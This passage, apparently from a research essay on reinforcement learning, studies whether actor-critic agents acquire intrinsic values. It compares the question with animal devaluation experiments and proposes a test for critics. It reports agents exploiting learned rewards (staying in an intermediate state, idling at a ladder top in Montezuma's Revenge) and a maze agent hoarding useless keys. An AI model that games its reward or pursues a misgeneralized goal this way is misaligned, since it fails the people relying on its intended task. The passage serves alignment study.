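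The mistake can greatly reduce the agent's true reward even when the bonus is small. Marklund and colleagues describe an environment with a common state that gives 0, an intermediate state that gives −1, and a goal that gives a large reward and then returns the agent to the common state. Suppose the goal gives 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance per step of leaving the common state. Going for the goal every time earns 0.97 per step on average. If a learned reward gives 5 for the intermediate state, the agent earns 5 per step of learned reward by staying there, but only about 1.03 by going for the goal. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

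In a real example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The agent could return to the top rung indefinitely, but completing the level, which required the key, would have ended the game.

### Whether the value guides action

A positive $I$ that survives further training would still leave the fourth premise open, because the actor doesn't consult the critic when it chooses an action. During training, the critic's influence depends on $\lambda$, the setting that determines how far the advantages rely on its values. Suppose the agent can enter either a room with a useless key, still valued at 0.9, or an empty room valued at 0. Both episodes end without a reward when the agent leaves the room. The first choice then has the higher advantage by

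$$0.81\,(1 - \lambda)$$

This is 0.81 at $\lambda = 0$, about 0.16 at 0.8, about 0.04 at 0.95 and 0 at 1. So at common settings of $\lambda$, a stale value in the critic pushes the actor only weakly towards the key.

The actor can also keep pursuing a key without any such push. The best-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who built a maze game from an idea by Matthew Barnett. The agent collects keys and gets a reward only for opening a chest, which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

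In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that agents may learn this goal because the maze offers keys more often than rewards.

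The agent's detours delay its remaining reward to collect keys that bring it nothing. This is good evidence about the actor, but Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's outputs only in CoinRun, where they found that the actor and the critic responded to different things. The critic's output for a surplus key is unknown.

Their training mazes could not have taught the critic the difference. Ignoring discounting, the reward still to come is the number of keys or the number of chests left, whichever is smaller. Chests never ran out first in training, so a critic that only counted keys would have been exact:

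| Keys left, including those held | Chests left | Reward still to come | Critic that counts keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Someone could run the trained critic on a maze edited to contain three keys and no chests, then remove the keys and compare the outputs. If the output barely changed, the surplus key collecting would come from the actor alone. A large change would show that the critic assigns value to keys even when there are no chests, but not that it would still do so after training in such mazes. The agents had not trained in the test mazes, so training had not yet corrected either network.

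### Devaluation tests in animals

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with rats. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1981 experiment in which Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride after the rats ate the pellets, which made them ill. When the rats next had access to the lever, these rats pressed it less than rats whose illness had not followed the pellets. The lever delivered no pellets in this test, so the rats couldn't learn from the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Freezing the critic likewise prevents it from learning while it is being tested.

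According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, the usual rule is that an action is goal-directed if the animal stops after devaluation and habitual if it continues. But a habit isn't the same as an intrinsic value, because a rat may press a lever automatically without valuing anything about it.

Balleine and colleagues tested a sequence of two actions that closely resembles the corridor. Thirsty rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get sugar water. After one session with sugar water, all 16 rats received injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness. Half received it right after the session and half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats injected right after the session performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. Someone who saw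 only this result might conclude that the first action had become an end in itself.

A second experiment ruled that out. All 16 rats were injected immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again, with the lever and the chain removed. These rats performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only water. The first action had therefore depended on the value of the sugar water, but its new value affected that action only after the rats tasted it again.

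A temporal-difference critic would fail this second test. Letting a rat taste the sugar away from the lever and the chain is like training the critic only in C, which leaves its value for K at 0.9 until the agent goes through K again. The critic's failure may therefore show only that it learns slowly, even though the same result in a rat would suggest an intrinsic value.

Psychologists test whether an animal values something, rather than acting out of habit, by seeing if it will learn a new action to get it. *The amygdala* describes a procedure in which the animal first learns that a tone or a light comes before food. It then gets two levers, one that produces the signal without food and one that does nothing. It has no habit of pressing either, so if it learns to press the first, the signal itself must be rewarding.

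The signal might still be rewarding only because it predicts food. To test this, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, devalued the food before introducing the lever, and the rats still learned to press for the signal. *On the origin of the reward function* treats this as proof that the signal had become valuable in itself. This is the strongest animal evidence for an acquired end, although the same review reports that such signals gradually stop motivating choices when no reward follows them. It is an open question whether they motivate choices again in a new setting. Similarly, a critic's stale values can disappear in the states it revisits but remain elsewhere.

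Distance from the reward matters in animals too. The review describes an experiment in which a light predicted food and a tone later predicted the light. After the food was devalued, rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. In the corridor, the value of A likewise outlasts the value of K.

### A devaluation test for critics

Animal researchers also check that the devaluation worked. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever after devaluation but visited the food dispenser less, which showed that the food had lost its appeal. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compared each mouse with itself by testing it once after it had filled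 up on the flavour it had worked for and once after it had filled up on a different one.

We can combine these precautions in a test for a critic:

1. Train an agent in corridors with a red key that opens a red chest and a blue key that opens a blue chest. Neither key gives a reward.
2. Empty the red chests and train the critic only at those chests, until its output there is close to 0. This is the check that the devaluation worked.
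3. Record the value of the red key. A value close to the old one is expected at this point and is not evidence of anything intrinsic.
4. Train the critic on full passes through the red corridors with the policy fixed, and record the red key's value after every visit. The blue key, whose chest still pays, shows whether the critic's outputs are drifting for some other reason.
5. If the red key's value settles above 0, check whether the training reward pays for the key and whether the critic can tell the red corridors from the blue ones.
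6. Freeze the critic and train a new actor with a low $\lambda$ in a maze with no rewards, where the red key lies off the shortest path to the exit. The new actor has no old habits, so if it learns to fetch the key, it must have learned this from the critic's values.

The fifth step matters because a network that confuses the two colours would give the red key some of the blue key's value indefinitely. The sixth step shows that the value can guide an actor, but the agent's original actor may have learned something else.

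Nobody seems to have published a test like this on a trained critic. Naderi and colleagues come closest, since they edit states and read the critic directly. They propose using such edits to find unsafe shortcuts in a critic before the shortcuts consistently influence behaviour. But their critic was frozen during each test, so they could not see whether a misplaced value would survive correction.
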